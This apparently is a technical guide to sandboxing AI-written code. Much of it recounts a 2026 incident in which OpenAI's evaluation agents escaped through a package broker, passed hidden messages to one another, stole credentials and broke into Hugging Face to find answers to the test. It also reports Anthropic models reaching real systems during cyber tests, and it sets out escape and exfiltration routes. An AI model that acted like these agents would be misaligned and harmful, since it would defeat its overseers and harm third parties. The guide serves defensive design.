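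Agents reached a public website through the rebuilt broker just after midnight UTC on 8 July, about 47 hours after it came online. Later that day, they began leaving messages again, this time in directory names.

On 9 July, two agents separately gained root access to the virtual machine beneath their sandbox, which this report classes as a host failure. One tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. It then got out by exploiting flaws in the broker. Over the next four days, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for answers to the evaluation.

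| Layer | What happened | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary between the sandbox and its host | Failed on 9 July | Required microVMs for all runs in this environment |
| Outbound network controls | Refused a direct connection on 9 July | Tightened them and added further layers |
| Limits on what the broker would fetch | Failed on 26 May and again on 8 July | Blocked known flaws, then removed the broker |
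| Separation between runs | Failed in May and again on 8 July | Removed the shared credential, then the broker |
| Protection of the broker's administrator access | Failed on 26 June, 13 July and 19 July | Rebuilt the broker, then removed it |

The network controls worked, but they allowed connections to the broker, which had its own internet access. Agents were using the broker to reach the internet on 8 July, a day before, by OpenAI's account, any of them gained control of the virtual machine. The service therefore failed before the host did, and the agents did not need to break out of the sandbox to get online.

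A stronger sandbox would therefore have left the route open. According to the technology news site The Stack, an OpenAI engineer gave a public talk on 1 July about why microVMs are the best sandboxes for agents. His reasons were good, but they did not apply to the broker.

The broker was also a way into OpenAI's own systems. On 9 July, agents began trying to make it store an altered container image under the name of a trusted one, and they succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence that any other run used the image. On 13 July, agents ran their own code on the broker and stole the key it used to sign administrator credentials. On 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets and, just over an hour later, took over the machine running the broker through a recently published kernel flaw. They also gained administrator rights over the surrounding cluster that day.

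### Why the first repairs failed

The early July repairs dealt with the flaws OpenAI knew about, but Artifactory is a large program that handles many kinds of package, and agents found other flaws. Every run could still reach the rebuilt broker, and the broker could still reach the internet, so any new flaw in the part that fetched packages could reopen the same route.

Removing the shared credential also accomplished less than it seems. According to OpenAI, an agent created the new message directories without logging in. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites release notes in which JFrog says that attackers could combine several of the flaws if the anonymous access setting was on. JFrog leaves it off by default and advises against using it in production. The agent's success suggests that OpenAI's broker accepted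 at least some anonymous requests, in which case removing a password could not keep agents out.

Rebuilding the broker deleted the old messages, but the model had trained while agents were exchanging them. OpenAI thinks this training made it more obvious to the model that the broker could be used as a message board. Rebuilding the broker does not undo that training, which is a reason to remove agents' ability to write to it rather than only delete their messages.

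In *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), JFrog's chief technology officer argues instead that the speed of repair is now the leading factor in security, and praises OpenAI for running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. Fast repairs matter because known flaws are easy targets. But OpenAI brought its rebuilt broker online within about six hours of opening the incident on 5 July, and agents got through it two days later. Faster patching would probably not have solved a problem caused by flaws that nobody had yet reported. The post is more persuasive when it warns that agents can use even a leftover upload credential as a shared memory.

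On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the research sandboxes' access to Artifactory, and later removed Artifactory from that environment. The company has not named a new package service. It says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach. High-risk runs may use only a cached internet service, and only for specific workflows. For other runs, that service can also fetch material live from the internet, but each case needs approval. In August, OpenAI said many of its paused workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments.

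### A broker without a way out

The July incident suggests a design in which the part that serves sandboxes has no internet access, and the part with internet access takes no instructions from sandboxes. The serving part is a store of approved packages. The other part is an importer, a separate program that brings packages in:

1. An engineer adds a package to the approved list, or a scheduled job finds a new version of one already on it.
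2. The importer downloads the package, and everything it depends on, from the public registry.
3. It holds the files for the waiting period, scans them for malware and records their checksums.
4. It copies the files to the store, where sandboxes can read them.

No request from a sandbox can trigger a fetch. If a program requests a package that is not in the store, the store returns an error. The operator can log the package's name for a person to review, but should not let the importer fetch every logged name overnight, because that would recreate the caching proxy with a delay.

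Sandboxes should have read-only access to the package store, so that runs cannot leave messages for one another. Read-only access is not quite enough with a caching proxy, because the proxy stores a file for each new request, and a later run might notice that the file is there. The approved set avoids this because its contents do not depend on what sandboxes request. Sandboxes should also have no access to the store's logs.

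Each run needs its own credential, which works only for that run and expires when it ends. A thief would gain little from a credential that gives ten minutes of read access to approved packages, and the operator can see from the logs which run made each request. This works only if the store refuses anonymous requests.

The store also needs its own network zone, where it can answer sandboxes and receive files from the importer but cannot open connections to anything else. An operator should assume that sandboxed code will take over the store one day. In OpenAI's case, the broker's machine was part of a cluster with valuable secrets. In a separate zone, code that took over the store would have access to very little beyond the packages.

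It could still alter those packages, so the installer should verify checksums. The expected values must come from outside the store, such as from a list that the orchestrator puts in the sandbox. Otherwise, the code could change both the package and its checksum. Pinning an image by its digest works the same way, and would have exposed the image that agents substituted in July.

The importer is now the most sensitive part of the design, because it handles files from strangers and can write to the store. It should unpack and scan packages in its own sandbox and never install them. A malicious package that gets past the scanner will still reach customers, but it will run in a sandbox and cannot contact its author through the store.

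| Failure | Caching proxy with a shared login | Read-only store with a separate importer |
|---|---|---|
| Inner failure | The code can write to the broker and make it fetch | The code can read approved packages |
| Runtime failure | The same, with a login that works for every run | The same, perhaps with a few short-lived logins |
| Host failure | The broker is a way out even if a separate firewall holds | The store offers no way out |
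| Service failure | The code may reach the internet and the broker's secrets | The code may alter packages, which checksums reveal |

### Changing the example service

The easiest improvement to the example service is to make its shared broker credential read-only, which an operator could do the same day. This would stop one customer's program from replacing a library that another customer's program will install. The route to the internet would stay open if the broker fetches packages on demand.

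The next step is to turn off fetching on demand. The operator can look through several months of logs, list the packages that customers actually used, and import those. In an invented example where 300 packages cover 99% of programs, about 100 of the service's 10,000 daily programs would need a package that had not been imported. The operator can get the real figures from the logs before changing anything. The orchestrator can give the model the approved list before it writes the code, so that it chooses another library when the usual one is missing.

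If the service also separates installation from execution, as described earlier for system-call filters, the orchestrator can issue a credential only for installation and revoke it before the AI-written program starts. Code that a package runs during installation can still use the credential, but only to read packages.

### Whether to have a broker at all

Some critics think that OpenAI's sandboxes should never have had a broker. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary" for installing software. He would have agents ask people or other agents outside the sandbox to put packages in a read-only location. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) describes the fault more generally as isolating the agents from one another while giving them all access to a shared component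 with a network connection.

OpenAI used a package broker because some runs needed packages to do useful work. Customers' reactions suggest that the need is real. In *Package installation broken in ChatGPT containers*, a July 2026 thread on OpenAI's user forum, people complained that ChatGPT's sandboxes could no longer install packages, and one said that their project had stopped as a result. In *ChatGPT container internal npm registry changed from HTTP 503 to HTTP 404* (2026), another customer reported that JavaScript packages were still unavailable on 2 August. The threads are evidence of demand for packages, but they don't establish what caused the failures or link them to the incident.

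As a workaround, the customers collected the packages on their own computers, compressed them into files of up to 500 megabytes and uploaded those to ChatGPT. If an operator removes a broker without offering an alternative, customers may bring in packages themselves, with no scan, waiting period or approved list.

An alternative is to install every package in the image. This eliminates the broker, along with its route to the internet, shared storage and credentials. Harmful packages remain a risk because whoever builds the image still has to download packages from somewhere. The build system does the importer's job, so it needs the same checks.

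A large image also has drawbacks. Every extra library may contain a flaw or give an attacker a useful tool, and two customers may need versions of a library that cannot be installed together. Adding one package means building and testing a new image. But Anthropic's code execution tool works with preinstalled libraries only, so a commercial service can manage without a broker.

Keirstead's read-only location is a good compromise. The importer puts approved packages on a disk, and each host mounts that disk read-only in its sandboxes. Customers can have different versions of the same library, because each sandbox installs only what it needs from the disk. No server has to answer requests from untrusted code, so attackers have no login to steal or complicated program to take over. His suggestion that agents could approve requests is riskier, since a malicious document that misleads the agent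 inside the sandbox might also mislead the one outside.

The disk is probably the better choice for the example service, because forecasting needs a limited number of libraries and a host can share one copy among its 20 sandboxes. A network store makes sense when the approved set is too large to copy to every host or changes many times a day. The operator should put the packages in the image or on the disk for runs that test whether a model can break into computers, because a model is most likely to find a flaw in a broker during those runs.

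## Network routes and credentials after an escape

Replacing the package broker with a read-only disk closes one route out of the example service, but code that escapes its sandbox may find others. The harm it can do depends mostly on what it can reach from outside the sandbox and whose permissions it has there.

Suppose code takes over two hosts through the same kernel flaw. One host can contact only the orchestrator and holds no credentials, so the code gets the files of the customers on that host. The other holds a cloud credential that grants read access to every customer's stored files, so the code gets all of them. An operator can decide beforehand what each host may contact and which credentials it holds, without knowing which flaw an attacker will find.

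Default-deny egress blocks all outgoing traffic except to destinations the operator has listed. The example service's filter already works this way and lists only the broker. As with an allow-list for system calls, a forgotten entry causes an error that somebody will report.

Segmentation divides a network into zones and controls the traffic between them. The operator could put the sandbox hosts in one zone and the billing database in another, with no route between them. Then code on a host could not attack the database directly, even if the database had a flaw.

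With workload identity, the platform issues each program its own credential, so other services can check which program is calling. Without it, a service may trust any request from an internal address, including one from a compromised host. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default and that its internal services must verify each other's identity before communicating.

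Network rules and credentials have to be designed together, because a stolen credential can let an attacker past a network rule. During the July 2026 incident, according to OpenAI, agents stole credentials for Hugging Face's VPN, the encrypted connection staff use to reach its private network, and used them to enrol an outside machine and get past the network restrictions around the company's code. A rule that allows access from any machine on the VPN therefore depends on keeping the VPN's credentials secure.

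### Routes that remain when the internet is blocked

A sandbox with no direct internet connection may still have a route out through other systems. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access in July, but the company concluded that this restriction "proved insufficient" because the sandboxes could reach shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links that led further out.

DNS lookups are an easily overlooked way for escaped code to leak data, and they work even if a firewall blocks every connection that follows. Before a program contacts a website, it requests the site's numerical address from a DNS server. If the local server doesn't have the address, it forwards the request to the server responsible for that name, which an attacker may control. The attacker can then read any data the code put in the name. A name can hold about 250 characters, enough for a password.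 A one-megabyte spreadsheet would take thousands of lookups, which monitoring could catch.

The egress policy in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* lets workloads contact the cluster's DNS server, so an operator who adopts it should also limit which names the server will look up. In the example service, sandboxes contact only the broker, so the operator can write the broker's address into each sandbox and block DNS entirely.

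Shared services can also provide a way out, as the package broker did at OpenAI. In May 2026, agents also reached the internet through a web cache that OpenAI provided for some research work, and set up a relay on a public hosting site. Allowing traffic by site name is weak protection when the site lets anyone publish files or run programs, because an attacker can open an account there. A proxy that inspects requests can allow reading from one folder and refuse everything else, which a firewall that checks only the site's name cannot do.

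Cloud interfaces can bypass the internet firewall. Many cloud networks have a private link to the provider's storage service, which other customers also use. Code that holds a key to an attacker's account on that service could copy files there without using the public internet. The operator should restrict the link to the company's own accounts.

### Where to enforce a network rule

A network rule, like a system-call filter, works only while the code does not control whatever enforces it. Code that compromises the guest kernel can disable a firewall inside the microVM, and code that compromises the host kernel can also disable the example service's filter. A firewall on a separate machine or in the cloud provider's network can keep working even after both kernels are compromised.

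A host filter may apply only to traffic from the sandboxes' virtual network cards. Code that takes over a virtual machine monitor can open a connection as an ordinary host program, bypassing those cards and therefore the filter. The operator also needs a rule for the sandbox runtime's own traffic.

| Failure | Rule inside the sandbox | Rule on the host | Rule outside the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner failure | Fails if the code can now change it | Holds | Holds |
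| Runtime failure | Bypassed | Holds if it covers the runtime's own traffic | Holds |
| Host failure | Bypassed | Fails | Holds unless credentials on the host can change it |
| Service failure | Lets permitted traffic through | Lets permitted traffic through | Lets permitted traffic through |

Software on each host usually enforces Kubernetes network policies, so code that controls a host's kernel can ignore the limits on that host's outgoing traffic. Other hosts will still apply their own rules to the traffic they receive. The weakness is easy to miss because an operator writes the policies once for the whole cluster. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* relies on such policies and lists the host's kernel among the components it trusts, so its network layer does not cover a compromised host.

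There is some evidence that an outer network rule can still work after an escape. On 9 July, an agent with root access to its virtual machine tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection. This suggests that they ran somewhere the agent did not control.

A firewall rule outside the host is also coarser than one on it. The firewall may be unable to tell apart traffic from the host's 20 sandboxes, and in that case it has to allow every destination that any of them needs. If one customer is allowed to use a weather service, code that controls the host can reach that service too. The operator should therefore keep the detailed rules on the host and add a broader limit outside it.

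### Stopping code from changing its own boundary

OpenAI's August 2026 redesign puts separate network controls at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster. Network gateways and independent firewalls enforce the restrictions. OpenAI bars high-risk code from accessing the internet, either directly or through another service, and monitors the remaining approved connections for intrusions, leaks and unusual traffic volumes.

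The incident also showed why the redesign tries to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own boundaries. On 19 July, agents used stolen cloud credentials to create public load balancers, which accept traffic from the internet and distribute it among servers. The credentials let them open a new route into the network without finding a hole in the firewall. According to OpenAI, this may have exposed a small part of its internal infrastructure.

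OpenAI's first response, on 20 July, was to block the creation of internet-facing load balancers, delete the private links to the web cache and initially deny all outbound traffic from the research sandboxes. The permanent design is meant to leave few if any outbound network paths, even if code takes over an entire cluster.

That is hard to achieve because code that takes over a cluster may gain its administrators' rights. The outer firewall remains independent only if those rights do not extend to it. A good way to ensure this is to put the firewall in a separate cloud account whose credentials never enter the cluster. The tools that install software need the same separation. The agents also obtained credentials for the platform that automatically builds and tests software for OpenAI's research environment. If such a platform could change both sets of network controls, one stolen credential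 would be enough to defeat both.

### An open connection that nobody noticed

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional company's network. The model was told it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that supplied the exercises.

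Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access, affecting three organisations. In the most serious case, the models reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. The two organisations that Anthropic could contact had not noticed the access. The models left through a connection that someone had mistakenly left open, so no sandbox boundary failed.

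Anthropic later said that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A second egress layer would have helped only if its settings did not come from the same misunderstanding as the first layer's. If one engineer had configured two firewalls in the belief that the exercise needed the internet, both would have let the traffic through.

A default-deny layer run by another team would have been much more likely to work, because someone would have had to ask that team for an exception, which might have exposed the disagreement. But an exception might already have been in place, since Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access. Irregular also reports that one of its scenarios caused problems for several customers, so one supplier's mistake can cause failures at companies that are otherwise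 unconnected.

A connection test would probably have been cheaper and more reliable than another firewall. The route was open whether or not a model used it, so one attempt to reach an outside address before the first run could have revealed it. Reading transcripts afterwards is a poor substitute, because a reviewer who picked 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

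Anthropic's full review was also incomplete, because its first search missed a set of transcripts. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity.

Anthropic admits that it had relied mostly on one safeguard, the setup of the test environment. By default, its cyber evaluations should now have no outside connection except to the model's API, with the API keys kept outside the sandbox. Testers must verify this configuration before every evaluation. The check should cover name lookups, internal services and cloud interfaces as well as an ordinary website, or it will miss the routes described above.

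### Keeping credentials away from the code

It is safest to keep credentials out of a sandbox altogether. Anyone who reads a standing secret, such as a database password that stays valid for months, can use it later from another computer. Engineers should keep such secrets out of the sandbox's image and environment settings.

Some platforms supply credentials automatically. Kubernetes, for example, normally gives each container a token for the cluster's control interface. A forecasting program does not need to manage a cluster, so the operator should turn off the automatic token for sandboxes.

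Cloud machines have a metadata service, an internal address where programs can get information about the machine they run on, often including temporary credentials for the cloud account. The operator should block sandboxes from reaching it. A block enforced on the host stops working if code escapes to the host, because the code can then contact the service as the host. The host's own cloud account should therefore have very few permissions.

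*Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends short-lived tokens that work with only one service and allow only the actions the job needs. In the July incident, what a credential allowed made a large difference. One agent obtained temporary credentials belonging to a Hugging Face machine. They let it read details of that machine and its workload, but the cluster refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Another agent used a token from a similar machine to read a secret belonging to the company's access-management tool. This gave it a list of about 54 connected destinations and a read-only administrator's view of a cluster.

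A one-hour token stolen at a random moment has 30 minutes left on average, but code that still controls the host can usually request a new token before the old one expires. A short lifetime therefore helps mainly after the operator has shut down the host, because copies that the attacker took elsewhere soon stop working.

Token expiry doesn't protect against an attacker who has the key that signs new tokens. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI found signing material left over from earlier activity and used it to create a new administrator credential. Signing keys therefore need stricter protection than the tokens they sign, preferably in a separate service that signs approved requests without releasing the key.

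### When code can use a secret it cannot read

An outside proxy can keep a credential away from the code while still letting the code do its work. The proxy handles each request in four steps:

1. The program sends a request without the credential.
2. The proxy identifies the run and checks whether its rules allow the destination, the action and the details of the request.
3. The proxy discards any credential that the program supplied, adds the real one and forwards the request.
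4. When the reply arrives, the proxy removes the credential if the service has repeated it, then passes the reply to the sandbox.

Any credentials the program supplies must be removed because it could otherwise use them to log in to an attacker's account on an approved service and store data there.

Suppose a customer of the example service connects a sales database so that generated programs can fetch the latest figures. The customer also uploads a spreadsheet containing hidden instructions that lead the model to write a program that deletes the sales records. The program never sees the database password, but a proxy that checks only the destination adds the password because the database is approved, and the database deletes the records. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with authority uses it on behalf of someone who lacks it.

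The operator can restrict what the proxy allows. A read-only database account prevents deletion, and a rule that allows access only to the sales table keeps payroll data out of reach. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends tokens that identify both the user and the agent, so that a service permits only actions that both may take. These tokens stop an employee from using the agent to see records that the employee couldn't open directly. They don't protect a customer who owns the database, because that customer has permission to delete its data. In that case, the proxy needs limits based on the task, such as allowing only requests for monthly sales totals.

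Even then, the program can read the totals and may misuse them. A malicious program can send exactly the same request as an honest one, so no check on the request can tell them apart. The egress rules have to limit where the data can go afterwards.

The proxy is still worth having because a misused credential is easier to contain than a stolen one. A stolen password works from anywhere until someone changes it. Code that can only send requests through the proxy loses access when the run ends, and the proxy logs every request.

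The proxy also needs to be on a separate machine, since code that takes over the host could otherwise read all the passwords the proxy holds. Even then, code that controls a host can send requests as any of the 20 sandboxes there, and so use 20 customers' authority without reading a password. Tying each sandbox's identity to its current run limits the exposure to customers who have work on the host while the code controls it.

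### Blast radius in the example service

The blast radius is the data, systems and people exposed when a given component is compromised. In the example service, an inner failure exposes one customer's session, while a host failure exposes 20 customers' sessions because their containers share the host's kernel.

Those 20 are only the customers present at that moment. With the 60 hosts and 10,000 daily programs assumed earlier, each host runs about 167 programs a day, so an attacker who went unnoticed for a day could see the data in about that many.

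If the operator gives each customer a virtual machine, and runs that customer's containers inside it, control of the kernel exposes one customer instead of 20. The physical machine beneath is still shared, so code that also breaks out of the virtual machine can reach the others:

| What the code controls | Containers on a shared host | One virtual machine per customer |
|---|---|---|
| One container | 1 customer | 1 customer |
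| The kernel beneath the container | 20 customers | 1 customer |
| The physical machine | 20 customers | 20 customers |

Suppose a dangerous program has a 1% chance of taking over the kernel beneath its container and, if it succeeds, a 10% chance of then breaking out of the virtual machine. On a host shared by 20 customers, it exposes 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 customers on average. If each customer has a separate virtual machine, it exposes 0.009 × 1 + 0.001 × 20 = 0.029, about a seventh as many. Most of the remaining exposure comes from the rare case in which both boundaries fail. These probabilities are invented, but separation helps under almost any assumption in which the second boundary sometimes holds.

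The table counts only customers whose data is on the machine, but a shared credential can put many more at risk. With the service's original read-and-write broker credential, code in one container could alter a package that sandboxes on all 60 hosts might install. SecurityBrief UK, relaying Hugging Face's account, reports that an intruder who controlled a host there obtained cloud and cluster credentials and used them to enter several internal clusters. Separate virtual machines therefore add little protection if they all hold the same powerful credential.

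Separation between customers seems to have held in one part of the July incident. One of OpenAI's agents gained root access in a container belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company that runs customers' code. In Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), Modal's chief technology officer says that the customer had let anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes without logging in, and that Modal's platform "was not compromised in any way". OpenAI's technical report gives the same account, but it quotes Modal's assurance as confirmation, so it is not an independent test of the platform.

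On that account, the inner failure affected only one customer inside Modal. The damage outside Modal was greater. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes the container as the base from which the agent ran its campaign. The boundary protected Modal's other customers, but the container could still send traffic to the internet. Default-deny egress would have made the container far less useful as a base, even if the agent fully controlled it.

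### What strict egress costs

Strict egress limits make some work impossible. Irregular argues for internet access in tests because real attackers use it, so a test without it may underestimate what a model can do. Anthropic accepts that some evaluations need the internet. For those, it plans to work with outside testers to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its permitted targets.

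Irregular has a point about realism, but an open connection is most dangerous in these runs, because the operator has told a model to attack something and has removed its usual safeguards. A copy of the websites that the exercise needs would preserve some of the realism. If an exercise requires the live internet, the operator should have to justify opening it for that exercise and use a monitor that can end the run.

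The example service would lose less without network access. A sales forecast may need exchange rates, public holidays or weather records, and the operator can download these every day and mount them read-only. The data may then be a day old, and customers who need a new source must wait for someone to add it.

For customers who need live information, the operator can split the work between two sandboxes. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* draws on the idea that serious harm usually requires a session to combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to communicate outside or change something. The first sandbox has web access but no customer files. It passes what it finds to the second, which has the customer's spreadsheet but no outbound network access. A web page with hidden instructions might still spoil the forecast, but code in the second sandbox would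 have no network route for sending the spreadsheet out.

The search terms can also leak data if the model writes them after reading the spreadsheet. The orchestrator should have the model write them from the customer's request alone. The model then cannot use the private figures to decide what to look up. This matters little for exchange rates, but it would be a real loss for a customer who wants the model to investigate an unexplained fall in sales.

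## Resource quotas and shutdown

Even strict network rules leave some routes open, since a sandbox must at least return its result. If code misuses one of those routes, resource limits slow the harm and a shutdown ends it. An operator should plan the two together, because slowing an attack helps little unless somebody uses the extra time to stop it.

### How control groups limit a sandbox

Control groups, the Linux feature that caps the resources a container can use, arrange all the processes on a machine in a tree. According to the kernel documentation, *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), each process belongs to exactly one group, and any process it starts begins in the same group. A program therefore can't get a second allowance by starting copies of itself. A limit on a group also applies to every group beneath it, and no setting lower in the tree can loosen it.

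In the example service, each of the 20 sandboxes on a host can have its own group with four limits:

- **Processor time.** The limit is an amount of time in each period, which is 100 milliseconds by default. A limit of 200 milliseconds per period lets the group keep two processors fully busy.
- **Memory.** Above a lower threshold, the kernel slows the group down and tries to reclaim memory. If the group reaches a higher threshold and the kernel cannot free enough, it kills a process in the group, or all of them if the operator chooses that setting.
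- **Process count.** Once the group has its maximum number of processes, attempts to start another fail. This stops a program that copies itself until the machine can do nothing else.
- **Disk traffic.** The limit is a number of bytes or operations per second on each disk.

Linux sets none of these limits by default, so a container without a configured limit may use all of the host's memory. Heo describes memory tracking as "not completely water-tight" and notes that a group can briefly exceed its maximum, so the host needs some spare memory. The processor limit does not cover processes that run at real-time priority, so sandboxes should not have the capability to request that priority.

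### Totals, rates and priorities

A quota caps a total, such as 1 gigabyte of stored files. A rate limit caps an amount per unit of time, such as 10 megabytes written per second. A scheduling priority determines how programs share a resource when several request it at once, but does not cap how much any of them can use.

Suppose the host has 32 processors and the operator gives its 20 sandboxes equal weights, which are the control-group version of a priority. Each sandbox gets 1.6 processors when all 20 are busy, but can use all 32 when the others are idle. Weights therefore protect customers from one another without wasting capacity, but a program that guesses passwords could use the whole machine all night if the other sandboxes stayed idle. A limit of two processors per sandbox would hold the program to a sixteenth of that speed, but would also leave processors idle when an honest customer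 could have used them.

| Setting | Example | What a harmful program can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Quota | 1 GB of stored files | Fill the gigabyte immediately |
| Rate limit | 10 MB written per second | Write 864 GB in a day |
| Priority | An equal share of the processors | Use the whole machine when the others are idle |

A rate limit and a time limit together cap how much of a resource a program can use in total. For example, a program limited to writing 10 megabytes per second and running for ten minutes can write at most 6 gigabytes.

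The sandboxes' memory limits can add up to more than the host has. If each of the 20 sandboxes may use 4 gigabytes and the host has 64, then 16 sandboxes at their limits would use all of it. This is usually a reasonable risk because few forecasts need the maximum at the same time, but a poisoned document that many customers upload could make many forecasts do so. Control groups can also reserve memory, and the operator should reserve some for the programs that monitor the host and stop sandboxes. Otherwise, those programs may fail if the host runs out of memory.

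### Disk space, time and money

The disk-traffic limit controls how fast a program writes, but not how much it stores. The operator needs a disk quota or a fixed-size disk to limit storage. Logs need a limit too, because a program that prints the same line forever could fill the host's log disk without storing anything in its own directory.

Time limits should cover elapsed time as well as processor time. A program that sleeps uses almost no processor time, but it still occupies memory and keeps its access to files and services. The orchestrator should enforce the deadline from outside the sandbox.

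The model's own work also needs a limit. OpenAI found that the more reasoning it allowed agents on a task in the July 2026 evaluation, the more likely they were to use the improvised message board. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved were 22% of the evaluation's 898 tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. This suggests that when a run lasts far longer than similar runs, the agent may be stuck and looking for another way to finish. A limit on time or tokens, the units of text that a model processes, would end such a run. It would also end some honest attempts at difficult tasks, so a service could let customers request more time.

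Spending limits matter when code obtains a cloud credential that lets it rent machines. A budget alert usually only sends a message, and billing data can arrive hours after the spending. A quota on the number of machines blocks extra rentals immediately. Suppose each machine costs $3 an hour. Without a quota, an intruder who rents 1,000 machines for eight hours costs the operator $24,000. If the example service has 60 hosts and a quota of 66, the intruder can rent only six more, which cost $144 over the same period.

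### Which limits still work after a failure

The host kernel enforces a container's resource limits, so a program that becomes root in the container cannot raise them unless the operator has given the sandbox write access to the files that set them. In a microVM, code that takes over the guest kernel can ignore the guest's control groups, but it still cannot use more memory or processors than the virtual machine monitor provides.

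If the runtime fails, a control group around the monitor still limits the code's resource use, provided the monitor runs as an ordinary user. If the monitor runs as root with full capabilities, the code may be able to change the limits or move itself to another group. One of the products that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested ran its monitor with these privileges.

Control groups fail if the host's kernel fails, so limits that have to survive a host failure must be enforced outside the host. If the host is a virtual machine, the hypervisor still limits its memory and processors. A separate network device can cap its traffic, and the cloud provider can refuse to create more machines. These limits also fail if a credential on the host can raise them.

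Services need their own limits, because misusing one may take hardly any memory or processor time. A mail server could, for example, accept at most five messages per session. It would also need an overall limit, since 1,200 sandboxes sending five messages each could still send 6,000.

| Failure | Control groups on the host | Limits outside the host |
|---|---|---|
| Inner failure | Hold | Hold |
| Runtime failure | Hold if the runtime cannot change its own group | Hold |
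| Host failure | Fail | Hold unless credentials on the host can raise them |
| Service failure | Barely affect permitted requests | Help if they apply to the service itself |

A limit can also hide a problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's responders found the unauthorised administrator account only after agents had overloaded the package broker. A rate limit on each run might have kept the broker working, and the responders might then not have found the account. Programs that repeatedly hit a limit should therefore trigger an alert.

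### What a bandwidth cap can protect

The amount of data that code can send out is the transfer rate multiplied by the time before somebody stops it. With a cap of 100 kilobytes per second, the time to copy something depends on its size:

| What the code copies | Size | Time at 100 kB per second |
|---|---|---|
| A credential | 2 kB | 0.02 seconds |
| One customer's spreadsheet | 1 MB | 10 seconds |
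| The spreadsheets of all 167 customers a host serves in a day | 167 MB | 28 minutes |
| A very large dataset or AI model | 1 TB | 116 days |

With the cap on outbound transfer rate, stealing a terabyte would take almost four months, which gives an operator time to notice. The cap doesn't give an operator time to notice the theft of a credential, because a credential is small enough to send almost instantly.

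Anthropic caps the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold its models' weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. It called these controls "preliminary" when it announced them on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). Because the weights are so large, a thief has to send an unusual amount of traffic, which security systems can then block. The company aimed to lower the limits over time until stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had taken over much of its systems.

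The announcement does not give the rate or any test of the cap. Anthropic's longer report on the same measures calls the cap experimental but describes a more immediate benefit. To set the limits, engineers had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why, which improved their ability to detect and respond to attacks. The report also presents the cap as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, if that becomes necessary. Rinberg, a researcher who has worked on the problem, later wrote that Anthropic "has adopted upload limits", which confirms the approach but not its effectiveness.

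The argument for capping uploads is strongest after a host failure. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt points out that a limit on total uploads could stop an attacker from stealing the weights even if they completely controlled the servers running the model. The limit is also fairly simple to enforce, and a device that only counts bytes has far less code to attack than a kernel or a package broker.

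The cap cannot be lower than the traffic customers need. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues roughly estimate that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is also about a terabyte in size. A single cap high enough for all that text could let an attacker copy the model out in about a day. Compressing the text would allow a lower cap, and so would setting a separate cap for each data centre, if an attacker could not combine them.

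An alert for unusual traffic is weaker than a cap. If a server normally sends 1 megabyte per second and the alert sounds at 2, code could send nearly another megabyte per second, or about 86 gigabytes a day, without triggering it.

A cap on outbound data would be of limited use to the example service because its most valuable files are small. It would slow the theft of many customers' spreadsheets, but not of one customer's. The operator would improve security more by keeping credentials off the hosts and blocking unnecessary destinations.

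### From an alert to containment

An alert does not limit any harm until somebody or something acts on it. Turning one into containment requires four things:

1. a signal from outside the compromised layer, so that the code cannot silence or fake it;
2. a person or an automatic rule with the authority to stop the run;
3. a way of stopping it that the code cannot block;
4. a rebuild from clean images with new credentials.

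OpenAI had several useful signals before and during the July incident. Its responses were very different:

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent use the message board and saw forbidden internet access | Agents continued to use the broker |
| 27 June | A security tool detected a port sweep | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
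| 4–5 July | The package broker stopped working | OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool detected unusual requests to the identity system | Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Evidence linked the agents to the break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI blocked the evaluation and cut the research sandboxes' network access |
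| 23–29 July | The investigation continued | OpenAI shut down the remaining work of the model family involved |

A port sweep is a search for machines that answer on particular network ports, often done to prepare for an attack. The responders on 27 June investigated the alert and traced it to an evaluation that was using the broker as a message board and a way into the network. Their explanation was largely correct, but the run continued. OpenAI does not explain why. One plausible reason is that a port sweep looks normal in a test of hacking ability.

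Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists this among several signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Two weeks after the alert, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's machines.

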